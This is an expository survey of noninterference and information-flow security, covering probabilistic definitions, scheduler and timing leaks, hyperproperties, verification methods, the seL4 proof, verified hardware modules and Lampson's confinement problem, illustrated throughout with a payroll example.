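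In *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, Ahmadian and Balliu illustrate the problem with a film subscription. Alice subscribes and watches a film, the subscription ends, and the program shows her the same film again. If she remembers the first showing, she learns nothing from the second, and the program is secure. If she remembers only the latest output, she learns from the second showing which film it is when the policy no longer allows it, and the program is insecure. Because the result depends on what the attacker remembers, Askarov and Chong require security against attackers with every kind of memory. Ahmadian and Balliu object that this can be too strict when only one kind of attacker is realistic.

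Their other objection concerns the policy change. Alice and Bob both let Eve learn their salaries, and a program shows Eve the average, 4,100. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve that Bob earns 3,000. If Eve remembers the average, she can work out that Alice earns 5,200. Askarov and Chong's condition counts this as secure when Eve has perfect memory, because the policy permits her to learn Bob's salary and she deduces Alice's from that and the average she already knew. Ahmadian and Balliu argue that the system should have refused Alice's change, since Eve already had part of the information it was meant to protect. They prove that if the system refuses all such changes, the attacker with perfect memory is once again the strongest.

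### The perfect reasoner and the pay scale

The knowledge definitions turn the comparison of two runs into a statement about what a person knows, which is much closer to what the payroll firm asked for, although the person is idealised. They can also describe partial leaks, such as the nine remaining pairs, and identify when a leak happens.

This attacker knows the program and draws every logical consequence of what they see. Under a fixed policy that is a safe assumption, because a slower reasoner will rule out fewer secrets. But it can overstate what an attacker learns from encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power might decrypt a published message and recover the salary inside, so the set of possible salaries can shrink to one even if nobody could do the calculation in practice. Halpern and O'Neill call this the problem of logical omniscience, and suggest replacing knowledge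 with *algorithmic knowledge*, which covers only what an agent with limited resources can compute. The sets also don't record which of the remaining secrets are more likely, which matters for systems that behave randomly.

Like the bridging argument, the calculation relies on a complete list of observations. If the engineer lists only the text of the labels, a clerk who also times the output may be able to rule out salaries that the calculated set still contains.

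The calculated set also leaves out what the clerk already knew. Birgisson and Sabelfeld account for this by intersecting the attacker's earlier knowledge with the set from each run. The clerk had read the pay scale on the noticeboard, so a label with Ada's grade leaves one salary in the intersection, although the program alone ruled out none.

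## What changes when the system is randomised?

The two-run definition of noninterference applies to deterministic programs, but many systems aren't deterministic. Some draw random numbers, and others run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that share memory and whose relative timing varies between runs. If a program can produce different outputs from the same secret, a difference between two runs no longer shows that the secret affected the output. Researchers therefore compare the set of possible outputs for one secret with the set for another.

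### Possible outputs and probable outputs

*Possibilistic noninterference* requires the set of possible low observations to be the same for every secret. *Probabilistic noninterference* requires each low observation to have the same probability for every secret. With the low inputs held fixed, and for any two secrets *h* and *h′*, the conditions are:

- possibilistic: {*o* : P(*o* | *h*) > 0} = {*o* : P(*o* | *h′*) > 0};
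- probabilistic: P(*o* | *h*) = P(*o* | *h′*) for every observation *o*.

The probabilistic condition implies the possibilistic one. In a deterministic program, where each secret leads to one output with certainty, they are equivalent.

Suppose the payroll firm tries to disguise high salaries by randomising the registered-post mark. The program prints the mark with probability 0.9 if the salary exceeds 5,000 and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Any salary can produce a label with or without the mark, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference, and the clerk can never rule out any salary. But if the clerk initially thought there was a 50% chance that Ada earned more than 5,000, seeing a mark raises that to 90%.

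The bridging argument fails for this program too, because it requires P(*o* | *h*) = P(*o*), which only the probabilistic condition guarantees. As before, the clerk gossips with probability 0.6 after a mark and 0.1 after a plain label. The chance of gossip is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 when Ada earns more than 5,000 and 0.15 when she earns less.

In a starker example from McLean in 1990, a system responds to a low user's request by printing either an earlier secret input or a random string of characters. McLean considered this system clearly insecure, but it satisfies *generalised noninterference*, a possibilistic definition, because any string it prints might have been the random one.

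A language model can illustrate the same problem. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The usual conversion makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score, which is never zero. If the software draws from this full distribution, without discarding unlikely tokens or rounding tiny probabilities down to zero, then any text within the length limit can follow any prompt.

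Suppose a developer puts Ada's salary in the model's instructions and the clerk asks for it. The set of possible answers is the same for every salary, so the model satisfies possibilistic noninterference, even if it gives the right answer 99% of the time. If it answers "5,200" with probability 0.99 when that is the salary, and one in a million when the salary is 3,000, a single answer of "5,200" multiplies the odds of 5,200 against 3,000 by 990,000. Under this sampling assumption every model passes the possibilistic test, so passing it is no evidence of secrecy. A useful guarantee for a program built around such a model has to be probabilistic. The developer can meet the probabilistic condition by keeping the salary out of everything the model receives.

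### Two threads and a coin

Randomness can leak a secret even when no instruction involves both the secret and a random number. Volpano and Smith (1999), in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, give a program with two threads, a high variable `x` that is either 0 or 1, and a low variable `y`:

- thread α: `(if x = 1 then (skip; skip)); y := 1`
- thread β: `skip; y := 0`

The command `skip` does nothing for one step. Before each step, the scheduler picks one of the two threads at random with equal probability, and once one thread finishes, the other runs alone. The last thread to assign to `y` sets its final value. For either value of the secret `x`, either thread can assign last, so `y` can end at 0 or 1 and the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference.

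The secret affects how long α takes. If `x` is 0, α takes two steps, one for the test and one for the assignment. If `x` is 1, it also runs the two `skip` commands, so it takes four. Thread β always takes two steps. The final value of `y` is 1 exactly when β finishes first, because α then makes the last assignment.

- When `x` is 0, three tosses are enough to settle which thread finishes first. Thread β does so if it wins at least two of them, which happens in 4 of the 8 equally likely sequences. The probability that `y` ends at 1 is therefore 1/2.
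- When `x` is 1, β has to get two steps before α gets four, and five tosses are enough to settle it. Thread β fails only if it wins none of the five (1 sequence) or just one (5 sequences). The probability that `y` ends at 1 is therefore 1 − 6/32 = 13/16.

An observer learns fairly little from one run. If `x` was equally likely to be 0 or 1, seeing `y` end at 1 raises the probability that `x` is 1 from 1/2 to 13/21, or about 62%. But an observer who runs the program 100 times on the same secret should see `y` end at 1 about 50 times if `x` is 0 and about 81 times if `x` is 1. Guessing that `x` is 1 when the count is at least 66, and 0 otherwise, is wrong less than once in a thousand attempts for either value of `x`.

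The observer may need only one run if the delay is longer. In Volpano and Smith's general version, a slower command *c* replaces each `skip`. If *c* takes 50 steps, `y` ends up different from `x` in fewer than one run in 10,000.

### Hiding the delay from other threads

Volpano and Smith's remedy is to run the conditional atomically, so the scheduler can't switch threads partway through and counts the whole conditional as one step. Whatever `x` is, thread α then needs two steps and `y` ends at 1 with probability 1/2.

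If a program passes a check for explicit and implicit flows and atomically runs every conditional or counted loop that tests a secret, the joint probability distribution of its final low values provably doesn't depend on its initial high values. The distribution has to be joint because two low variables could each look like a fair coin toss but be equal only when the secret is 1.

This remedy restricts what programmers can write. An atomic loop that never ended would freeze every other thread, so Volpano and Smith ban `while` loops from atomic sections. They also ban `while` loops whose conditions depend on secrets. Smith, in *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow*, called these restrictions severe and replaced them with a rule about the order of commands. If a command's running time depends on a secret, no assignment to a low variable may come after it in the same thread. A thread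 that uses only high variables can then use secrets in its loop conditions.

Smith's rule also lets programmers hide a delay by padding the shorter branch. In the two-thread program, adding `else (skip; skip)` makes α take four steps for both secrets. The probability that `y` ends at 1 is then 13/16 for both, so the program satisfies the definition.

These guarantees cover only leaks from one part of the program to another. Volpano and Smith considered downloaded code running on a trusted computer, which can deny the threads access to a real-time clock. Someone timing the program from outside could still notice that an atomic section took longer with one secret than with another.

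### When a possibilistic proof is enough

Probabilities make proofs harder, so researchers have looked for conditions under which a possibilistic proof also establishes the probabilistic property. Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow put one such condition on the scheduler in *Noninterfering Schedulers*. They call a thread visible if it will at some point affect what the attacker sees, directly or through threads it starts, and invisible otherwise. A scheduler is noninterfering if each visible thread is as likely to be the next visible one to run as it would be if the invisible threads had never existed.

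The coin-tossing scheduler qualifies. If the only threads are A and B, both visible, A runs before B with probability 1/2. If an invisible thread C joins them, each thread has a 1/3 chance of running at any given step, and the probability that A runs before B is 1/3 + (1/3)² + (1/3)³ + …, which is still 1/2.

A standard round-robin scheduler, which gives each thread a fixed number of steps in turn, also qualifies. Popescu and colleagues give a variant that doesn't, which allows one step in the first turn, two in the second, three in the third and so on. Under this variant, an invisible thread can change the order in which visible threads run. Suppose visible thread A takes the first turn, invisible thread C the second and visible thread B the third. After B takes two steps, it has one left. Without C, B would have had the second turn, and after its two steps it would be A's turn again.

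Popescu and colleagues prove that a program satisfying a strict form of possibilistic noninterference also satisfies probabilistic noninterference under any noninterfering scheduler. The attacker then sees each sequence of changes to the low variables with the same probability, whatever the secret is. The strict form requires two runs that start with the same public data to match each other's visible actions step by step until neither has any left to take.

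The two-thread program fails the strict form because its secret delays a visible assignment, and this delay can leak the secret even under a noninterfering scheduler. The strict form accepts a service that keeps starting three threads, one that updates a private database and two that update a public one. The private update may take longer with some secrets, but nothing visible waits for it.

*Abstractions of non-interference security* (Hoang, McIver and colleagues, 2014) gives a different condition, for programs that deliberately release part of a secret. Every possible secret must be equally likely at the start, and the paper restricts the programming language so that the secrets still possible remain equally likely. In one of its examples, a program picks a secret from 0, 1 and 2 at random and reveals whether it is odd. If it is even, 0 and 2 remain, each with probability 1/2. The set of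 remaining secrets determines their probabilities, so an attacker who knows the set gains nothing by also considering probabilities.

### Choices that a design leaves open

A specification often leaves choices to whoever builds the system, and computer scientists call making these choices *refinement*. Refinement preserves ordinary correctness, because if every run the specification allows is acceptable, so is every run that remains. But it can break possibilistic noninterference, a problem researchers call the refinement paradox.

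O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, give the example of a program that reads a secret and then outputs either 0 or 1 to the low user. As a specification, this satisfies possibilistic noninterference, because both outputs are possible with every secret. One programmer might implement it by tossing a coin, which leaks nothing. Another might output 0 when the secret is even and 1 when it is odd. The specification allows every run of that second version, but the output reveals whether the secret is odd. The specification was secure only because an output of 0 could also have come from an odd secret, and the second programmer removed the runs in which it did.

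O'Neill and colleagues respond by treating a program's choices as a list fixed before the run and requiring the program to be secure for every possible list.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that secret and public choices need separate lists. For example, a program might first check a secret bit and, only if it is 0, make a dummy choice between two commands that do nothing. It then chooses a public output of 0 or 1. With a single list that begins 1, 0, a secret of 0 uses up the 1 on the dummy choice, so the program outputs 0. A secret of 1 skips the dummy choice, so the program outputs 1. Because the output can reveal the secret in this way, they also recommend separate streams of pseudorandom numbers for secret and public choices. Their lists can't represent a choice that depends on the program's variables during the run, so someone still has to make sure the builder doesn't use the secret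 to make the public choice.

*Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* removes the problem by allowing no visible randomness. With the public inputs fixed, the observer must see the same thing in every run, so a builder or scheduler has no visible choice to exploit. But the condition also rejects harmless programs. It rejects the service with two databases because two threads race to update the public one, even though no secret affects the outcome.

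### An insider who sees the random bits

Wittbold and Johnson described a leak in 1990 that doesn't depend on a poor implementation. In O'Neill and colleagues' version, the program repeats four steps:

1. It picks a random bit *x*.
2. It shows *x* to the high user.
3. It reads a bit *y* from the high user.
4. It sends *x* xor *y* to the low user, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

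If the low user can't predict the random bit *x*, it hides *y* completely. When *x* is a fair coin flip, the low user sees 1 with probability 1/2 whether *y* is 0 or 1.

Yet a high user can send a bit *z* by entering *y* = *z* xor *x*. The low user then receives *x* xor (*z* xor *x*), which is *z*. For example, to send 1, the high user enters 1 if the random bit is 0, and 0 if the random bit is 1. The low user sees 1 in both cases. The low user still can't tell what the high user entered, so a definition that protects only the inputs doesn't rule out this leak.

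The low user has instead learned something about the high user's *strategy*, the rule that chooses the high user's next input based on everything the high user has seen so far. Wittbold and Johnson's definition, *nondeducibility on strategies*, requires that anything the low user might see under one high strategy also be possible under every other. The program fails this requirement because the strategy for sending 1s never produces a 0.

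Strategies don't raise this problem for the deterministic programs in Clark and Hunt's *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*. If no sequence of high inputs can change what the low user sees, it doesn't matter what rule the high user follows to choose the inputs.

Removing the step that shows *x* to the high user can fix Wittbold and Johnson's program. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the low outputs then have the same probabilities under every high strategy, provided the coin is fair. If *x* were 1 with probability 0.6, the low user would see 1 with probability 0.6 when *y* is 0 and 0.4 when *y* is 1.

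Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, are concerned with Trojan horses, which are programs that look useful but have a hidden purpose. A Trojan horse in the officer's spreadsheet might be able to read every salary but have no way to reach the clerk except through the shared system. An officer who wanted to tell the clerk a salary would have easier ways to do it, such as passing a note in the park, which is Gray and Syverson's example.

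### Joining secure components

Wittbold and Johnson's program also shows why engineers can't always prove a system secure by checking its components one at a time. Suppose an engineer connects the program's high side to a converter that reads a secret bit *s*, takes in each random bit *x* and sends back *s* xor *x*. The converter has no low outputs, so it can't leak anything by itself. The original program satisfies possibilistic noninterference for its inputs. But when the two are joined, the converter does automatically what the insider did by hand, and the low user receives *s*.

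McLean reports that Daryl McCullough abandoned generalised noninterference because a system can fail to have it even when all its components do. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) replaces it with a stronger property, *restrictiveness*, which a system has whenever all its components have it.

The joined system above contains a loop because the random bit goes out to the converter and comes back as part of its reply. McCullough had conjectured that noninterference survives composition when there are no such loops. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved this and gave a method for preserving noninterference when the joined components do form loops.

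Restrictiveness is still possibilistic, though. Gray and Syverson note that a system can satisfy it and yet have covert channels that work through probabilities.

### Strategies, probabilities and clocks

Gray and Syverson's definition covers both strategies and probabilities. They consider a trusted central system that serves untrusted high and low programs. Nobody can assign probabilities to how an untrusted program will behave, so they suppose that an imaginary adversary fixes its behaviour before the run. Once the adversary has chosen, only the random choices remain, and the possible runs form a tree with a probability on each branch.

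O'Neill and colleagues adapted the definition to programs in which users follow strategies. With the low user's strategy fixed, every sequence *t* of low inputs and outputs must satisfy

P(*t* | *s*) = P(*t* | *s′*)

for any two high strategies *s* and *s′*. To calculate P(*t* | *s*), one multiplies the probabilities along each path of the tree for *s* that produces *t*, then adds up the results. In Wittbold and Johnson's program, the low output 1 has probability 1 under the strategy for sending 1s and probability 0 under the strategy for sending 0s.

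Gray and Syverson's model also includes time. It advances with the ticks of the best clock that the high and low programs share, and it records an input and an output on every channel at each tick. Sending nothing new counts as a signal. O'Neill and colleagues leave time out, so a program that gives the same low outputs sooner with one secret than with another can satisfy their definition but not Gray and Syverson's.

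Gray and Syverson describe their definition as an ideal and say that real systems are too complex to meet it while remaining useful. This is one reason to measure how much a system leaks instead of requiring that it leak nothing.

### Choosing a definition

The payroll firm needs a probabilistic surrogate for its requirement that the clerk learn nothing about salaries from the labels. The right version depends on who can observe and act. The joint distribution of final values is enough if the observer sees only the end of a run, but if the observer can watch the low variables change, the firm needs the condition on whole sequences that Popescu and colleagues use. The definition must cover strategies if an untrusted program on the high side can react to what it sees, and it must also cover time if that program shares a clock with the low side.

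Possibilistic noninterference is the right stand-in for a weaker requirement, that nobody can use the labels to prove what Ada earns. The randomised registered-post mark meets that requirement, since a marked label is always consistent with a low salary. The property is also useful as a step in a proof when nobody knows the probabilities yet, as long as the engineer later shows that the scheduler or the distribution of secrets satisfies one of the conditions above.

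A probabilistic definition also adds an assumption about the world to the bridging argument. The random numbers must have the distribution assumed in the proof, whatever the secret is, and the observer must not be able to predict them. Software usually computes its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the clerk learns the seed, they can work out every bit *x* that Wittbold and Johnson's program will pick, and then recover every *y* those bits were supposed to hide.

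## How is noninterference checked, and what has been proved?

Suppose an auditor at the payroll firm finds an old label that reads "Ada, Mill Lane, registered post", and knows that Ada earned 5,500 when the program printed it. The auditor can't conclude that the program leaks, because a secure program that puts "registered post" on every label would have printed the same thing. No single run can prove that a program leaks, because some other program that ignores the secret would give the same output.

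Two runs of a deterministic program can show a leak. If the auditor changes the salary to 4,000, keeps the name and address the same, and finds that the mark disappears, the program violates noninterference. Matching labels would rule out a difference only between those two salaries for that name and address. Testing every whole-number salary below 10,000 takes 10,000 runs, which the auditor would have to repeat for every name and address the clerk might type, so covering every case requires a proof about the program.

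### Properties of sets of runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a general account of requirements that cannot be checked one run at a time. They represent a system as the set of all its runs. An ordinary property specifies which runs are acceptable, and a system has the property if all its runs are acceptable. For example, a single bad run is enough to refute "The program never writes to the network after reading a file." A *hyperproperty* specifies which sets of runs are acceptable, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on which other runs the system has.

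Hyperproperties also occur outside secrecy. For example, a service contract might require the mean response time over all runs to be under a second. This is a hyperproperty because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are. Requiring the mean within each run to be under a second would be an ordinary property.

Smith's termination-insensitive definition for deterministic programs compares pairs of finished runs, so two finished runs are enough to show that a program violates it. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if *k* runs are always enough to show a violation, which makes Smith's definition 2-safety. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) explains that the evidence must be a finite number of runs observed for a finite time. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives transitivity as an example of a requirement that takes three runs.

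Noninterference falls outside this class if termination counts as an observation. With the program `(if h = 0 then loop forever); l := 0`, an observer may find that one run has finished and another is still going after a million steps, but the slow one might finish later. No finite observation can therefore refute the property. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) splits this stricter property into two parts. The first forbids learning from the outputs that appear, and finite evidence can refute it. The second, which finite evidence cannot refute, requires two runs either both to make progress or both to go silent forever.

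Possibilistic versions fall outside the class for another reason. Generalised noninterference requires that for any runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ there is a run *r*₃ with

high-in(*r*₃) = high-in(*r*₁) and low(*r*₃) = low(*r*₂),

where low(*r*) is everything the low user enters or sees. Suppose a program prints 0 when the secret is 3 and prints 1 when the secret is 4. This looks like a leak, but a secure program that can print either digit with any secret could have produced both runs. To refute the property, someone has to show that some third run is impossible, and no collection of observed runs can show that. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) accordingly notes that generalised noninterference is not *k*-safety for any *k*.

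The classification also explains the refinement paradox. A possibilistic property can fail because a run is missing, so a builder who removes runs can break it. This can't happen with a property that fails only when the system contains a bad pair of runs.

### Undecidability and the cost of finite cases

No tool can correctly decide noninterference for every program. To see why, take any program P that needs no input and doesn't mention `h` or `l`, and add one assignment:

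`P; l := h`

If P halts, the assignment copies the secret, so the program violates noninterference. If P never halts, the assignment never runs and the low user learns nothing, so the program satisfies noninterference, whether or not termination counts as an observation. A tool that always correctly determined whether a program satisfies noninterference would therefore also determine whether P halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

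If two finished runs of a program reveal a leak, a tool can eventually find them by trying more and more pairs of inputs and running the program longer on each. But no tool can eventually confirm the security of every secure program, because such a tool could also be used to recognize every program that never halts, which is impossible.

For systems with a limited amount of memory, a tool can always decide the question, though the check may take too long to be practical:

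| System | Version | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| machine given as a list of *n* states | deterministic | at most *n*² pairs of states to examine |
| program without loops, on bits | deterministic | coNP-complete |
| program with loops and limited memory | deterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| machine given as a list of states, with choices left open | possibilistic | at least as hard as any PSPACE problem |

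A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. No known method solves either kind of problem quickly in every case.

One way to check noninterference is to run two copies of Goguen and Meseguer's machine side by side from the same initial state. Both carry out low users' commands, but only the first carries out high users' commands, so the second follows the purged history. If a low user could ever see a difference between the two copies, the machine violates noninterference. A machine with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs of states to check, but one that stores just a 32-bit salary has over four billion states and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) describes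 work by van der Meyden and Zhang that similarly turns noninterference into safety properties, which existing verification software can check.

The results for programs use small variations on the halting argument. Suppose F is a logical formula over secret bits other than `h`. The program `l := 0; if F then l := h` leaks exactly when some values of those bits make F true, so proving it secure means proving that F has no solution. For programs with loops and limited memory, `P; l := h` again leaks exactly when P halts, and deciding whether P halts is PSPACE-complete.

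For the possibilistic case, suppose a secret bit decides which of two machines runs, and both machines make unpredictable choices. The system is secure exactly when the two machines can produce the same sequences of outputs. Deciding whether they can is also PSPACE-complete.

A practical tool therefore must reject some secure programs, rely on a person for part of the proof, or run the risk that it may never return an answer. The program `if h then l := 1 else l := 1` illustrates these limitations in three common methods. It is secure because `l` ends at 1 whatever `h` is.

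### Security type systems

A security type system checks the labels on variables without running the program. It calls an expression high if the expression contains a high variable, and low otherwise. It also keeps track of a *context*, which is high inside any branch whose condition is high. The two main rules are:

- **Assignment.** `x := e` passes if `x` is high. If `x` is low, it passes only if both `e` and the context are low.
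- **Branching.** `if e then c1 else c2` passes if both `c1` and `c2` pass in the new context, which is high if `e` or the old context is high.

A sequence of commands passes if each command does. The assignment rule stops the direct leak `l := h`, and together with the rule for conditionals it stops implicit flows such as `if h then l := 1 else l := 0`.

Passing guarantees noninterference because two runs that start with the same low values keep their low variables equal. A low expression has the same value in both runs, so if a condition is low, both take the same branch. If the condition is high, they may take different branches, but no command that passes in a high context assigns to a low variable.

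The type system rejects `if h then l := 1 else l := 1`. The condition is high, so each branch has a high context, and neither may assign to `l`. The rules don't compare the two assigned values, so they reject the program even though both branches do the same thing. The rules also reject every program of the form `P; l := h`, including those in which P never halts.

The check is fast, however, and the programmer doesn't have to prove anything, only write the labels and rewrite any code that fails. The payroll program that counts payslips and calculates tax passes unchanged. The rejected example passes once the programmer shortens it to `l := 1`.

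### Self-composition

Self-composition turns a question about two runs of one program into a question about one run of a longer program. A tool copies the program, gives the copy its own variables, and puts the two together:

`if h then l := 1 else l := 1; if h2 then l2 := 1 else l2 := 1`

The tool then tries to prove that if `l` and `l2` are equal at the start, they are equal at the end, whatever `h` and `h2` are. Both branches of the first conditional leave `l` at 1, and both branches of the second leave `l2` at 1, so the proof succeeds. This method therefore accepts the program that the type system rejected. If the second branch of the original program assigned 0 instead, the tool would find a counterexample with `h` true and `h2` false, which gives two runs that reveal the leak.

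Ordinary program verifiers can carry out such proofs about two copies of a program, and Clarkson and Schneider extend the approach to all *k*-safety properties. The proofs are difficult because they depend on what the program computes. A program with ten two-way branches in a row can have 1,024 paths, and two copies run one after the other can have over a million. Loops are harder still. Suppose a program adds a million public numbers into `l`. If the second copy starts only after the first has finished, the verifier needs an exact description of the sum to prove that both copies reach the same one. Running the copies in step is easier because the verifier only has to show that the two totals are equal after each addition.

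If either copy runs forever, the doubled program never reaches the comparison, so the method establishes only termination-insensitive noninterference. Doubling is also not enough for generalised noninterference, where the verifier must show that a suitable third run exists. *Hyper Hoare Logic* provides proof rules for such properties. It can also disprove a property by proving what is essentially its negation.

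### Unwinding

In Goguen and Meseguer's machine, users can issue any number of commands, so there are infinitely many histories to consider. Unwinding replaces them with conditions on one command at a time. The prover chooses an equivalence relation ≈ between states, intended to mean that the low users can't tell the states apart now or later. Rushby's version of the method requires three things:

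- If *s* ≈ *t*, every low user sees the same thing in *s* and *t*.
- If *s* ≈ *t*, then the same command from a low user leads from *s* and *t* to equivalent states.
- A command from a high user leads from any state *s* to a state equivalent to *s*.

The proof that these conditions are enough compares two machines that start in the same state. One runs the full history and the other runs the purged history. Each low command runs on both machines and keeps their states equivalent. Each high command runs only on the first machine and leaves it in a state equivalent to its previous one. The final states are therefore equivalent, so the low users see the same thing on both machines.

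The conditions are usually easy to check once somebody has found the right relation. For `if h then l := 1 else l := 1`, only the first two conditions matter, because the secret is in memory from the start and no high user issues commands. One relation that works treats two states as equivalent if `l` has the same value in both and both are at the same stage (about to test, about to assign, or finished), regardless of which branch each run has taken. Equivalent states then remain equivalent after every step, which completes the proof. Requiring both states to be at the same line of code would fail, because the test of `h` sends the two runs to different lines.

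### The proof of seL4

A payroll firm that runs the officer's software and the clerk's on the same computer relies on the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and processor time, to keep them apart. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented what they believed was the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few basic services. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that implement the seL4 microkernel.

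When the computer starts, an initial program divides it into partitions and hands out *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that let their holder use a particular object, such as a block of memory. The capabilities determine which partitions may send information to which others. The proof assumes that all software in the partitions is malicious and working together.

The property proved for seL4 is a form of *nonleakage*, von Oheimb's condition for information held in a system's state. It requires that, after any number of steps, a partition's contents depend only on the partitions that may send it information, directly or through others, and on the scheduler, which decides which partition runs. It doesn't hide that other partitions have run. seL4 gives each partition fixed turns on a fixed schedule, and the proof assumes that every partition may know that schedule. Murray and colleagues proved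 the property by unwinding, which here means proving an equivalent condition on single steps.

Murray and colleagues did most of this work on a 4,970-line abstract specification. An earlier project had spent about 25 person-years proving that the C code does only what the specification allows. To carry their result over to the code, Murray and colleagues needed a version of noninterference that is preserved under refinement, so they had to remove every choice the specification left open that a partition might observe. This took about 23 person-months. The information-flow proof is 27,756 lines long and took about 26 person-months, and adding a scheduler for partitions took two more person-months. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

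The proof also exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own capability might find out whether another partition still holds one. The team ruled this out by assuming that the initial program stores a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions in a place no partition can reach, so that no partition ever deletes the last copy.

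Murray and colleagues list three ways in which published security proofs have failed: the proof contained an error, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property was too weak. Machine checking makes the first very unlikely. The assumptions are a matter for whoever deploys the system:

- The compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code work correctly.
- The initial program has set up the partitions and capabilities correctly.
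- Devices can't write directly to memory, and they don't interrupt running programs, except for the timer.
- Partitions can't communicate through external devices.

The hardware assumption is broad. Murray and colleagues imagine someone moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgetting to clear them between partitions. One partition could leave a message in those registers for the next, and the proof might still hold because the hardware model doesn't include them.

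The property leaves out fine-grained timing. A partition can overrun its turn by making a system call just before the turn ends, and the next partition may detect the delay. Partitions can also affect each other's speed through shared caches, a problem that later research on *time protection* addresses.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues have since described a proof that the kernel's compiled binary correctly implements the C code. This replaces the assumption about the compiler with a theorem, but the other assumptions remain.

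### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a small device that keeps a cryptographic key and uses it on request, for instance to sign certificates. Such a device can't satisfy noninterference, because each signature depends on the secret key. Its maker wants it to output the signatures and reveal nothing else, including through its timing.

Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, define this requirement and introduce Knox, a framework for proving that a device meets it. The definition compares a real device with an imaginary one. An attacker connected to the real device can set its input wires and read its output wires at every clock tick. The imaginary device contains an *emulator*, a program that doesn't have the key and can get only the answers that the specification allows, such as a signature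 on a given message. If the emulator can reproduce everything that appears on the real wires, including the timing, then the wires reveal nothing beyond those answers.

Suppose the real device takes longer to sign when the key begins with a 1. The emulator has to run on dummy data, so it can't match the device's timing, and the proof fails. Because the proof covers the whole digital circuit, it also fails if a compiler or the processor introduces the delay.

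Knox compared the circuit with its specification in a single step, which was too hard for devices that do public-key cryptography. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues describe a successor, Parfait, which divides the proof into steps between five descriptions of the device, from the specification down through the program's source code to the circuit. They verified two applications, a certificate signer and a password hasher, each on two processors. For the signer on the larger processor, a 40-line specification describes everything that 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware description can reveal.

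Checking the hardware part of that proof took 80 hours of computing, compared with about six minutes for the password hasher. Moving to the second processor took two hours of a developer's time and ten lines of new proof. The verified signer produces only 1.1 signatures per second, while two commercial devices produce 12.5 and 13.7. Most of the delay comes from the verified compiler, which generates slower code than an ordinary one.

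Parfait relies on people to read the 40-line specification and agree that it releases only what it should. If the specification included a command to print the key, the proof would still succeed. People also have to trust that the cryptography prevents an attacker from calculating the key from the signatures. Some links between the machine-checked proofs are argued only on paper, and one of the two compilers has only a partial paper proof. The attacker in the model controls the computer that the device is plugged into but can't measure the device's power use, temperature or radio emissions.

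The signer computes its random-looking numbers from a second secret key, so its specification is deterministic. Many modules instead contain a physical source of random numbers, and Zhao (2024) extended the definition to cover them.

### Processors that run untrusted programs

In *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, Lau (2026) proves results about processors that run untrusted code as well as trusted code, unlike hardware security modules, which run one trusted program at a time. One of her methods, MTIsolation, compares programs that share a processor with programs on separate machines, connected only by channels listed in the specification. If no program can distinguish the two arrangements, even by timing, then an attacker on the same chip learns no more than one elsewhere on the network. In the specification, each switch between programs replaces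 the old machine with a new one, so nothing left in a cache can carry a secret to the next program. Lau proved this property for a multicore RISC-V processor design.

A program's own running time can reveal its secrets even when it runs on a separate machine. Lau's other method, Granite, addresses this by stating which events may affect the processor's timing. These events include the memory addresses a program uses and the conditions on which it branches, but not the data it stores.

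Granite requires the delay to be a function of public information alone, without specifying the function. A list of permitted delays would be subject to the refinement paradox, because a designer could let a secret decide which delay occurs. Lau combined a processor proof of this kind with a check on a compiled program for the Salsa20 cipher, giving a single theorem that the program leaks no secrets through the circuit's behaviour at any clock cycle.

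While proving this, she found a mistake in the specification. It treated some values written to the registers that control interrupts as secret, but those values are addresses the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so they have to count as public. Lau says that the proofs can't protect against attacks that exploit a mistake still in the final specification. The proofs also leave out power, temperature and radiation. The processors she verified carry out instructions in order, whereas most fast processors rearrange them.

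## How do timing and hardware side channels break the implication?

The proofs about seL4 and hardware security modules assume that the attacker can't measure certain things, such as power use or, for seL4, small delays. If a real attacker can measure one of them, the secret can leak even though the proof is correct. Computer scientists knew about this problem before they had the term "noninterference".

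### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The payroll firm might give its salaries to a tax calculator that another company owns. To *confine* the calculator is to make it unable to pass the salaries to its owner. Access control can stop it from sending messages or writing to its owner's files, but Lampson listed subtler routes:

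- The calculator can hide figures in its bill, like the tax program in Smith's example.
- Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The calculator can open and close such a file while its owner's program keeps trying to write to it, and each success or refusal carries one bit.
- The calculator can switch between heavy and light use of the machine, and its owner's program can notice when the machine slows down.

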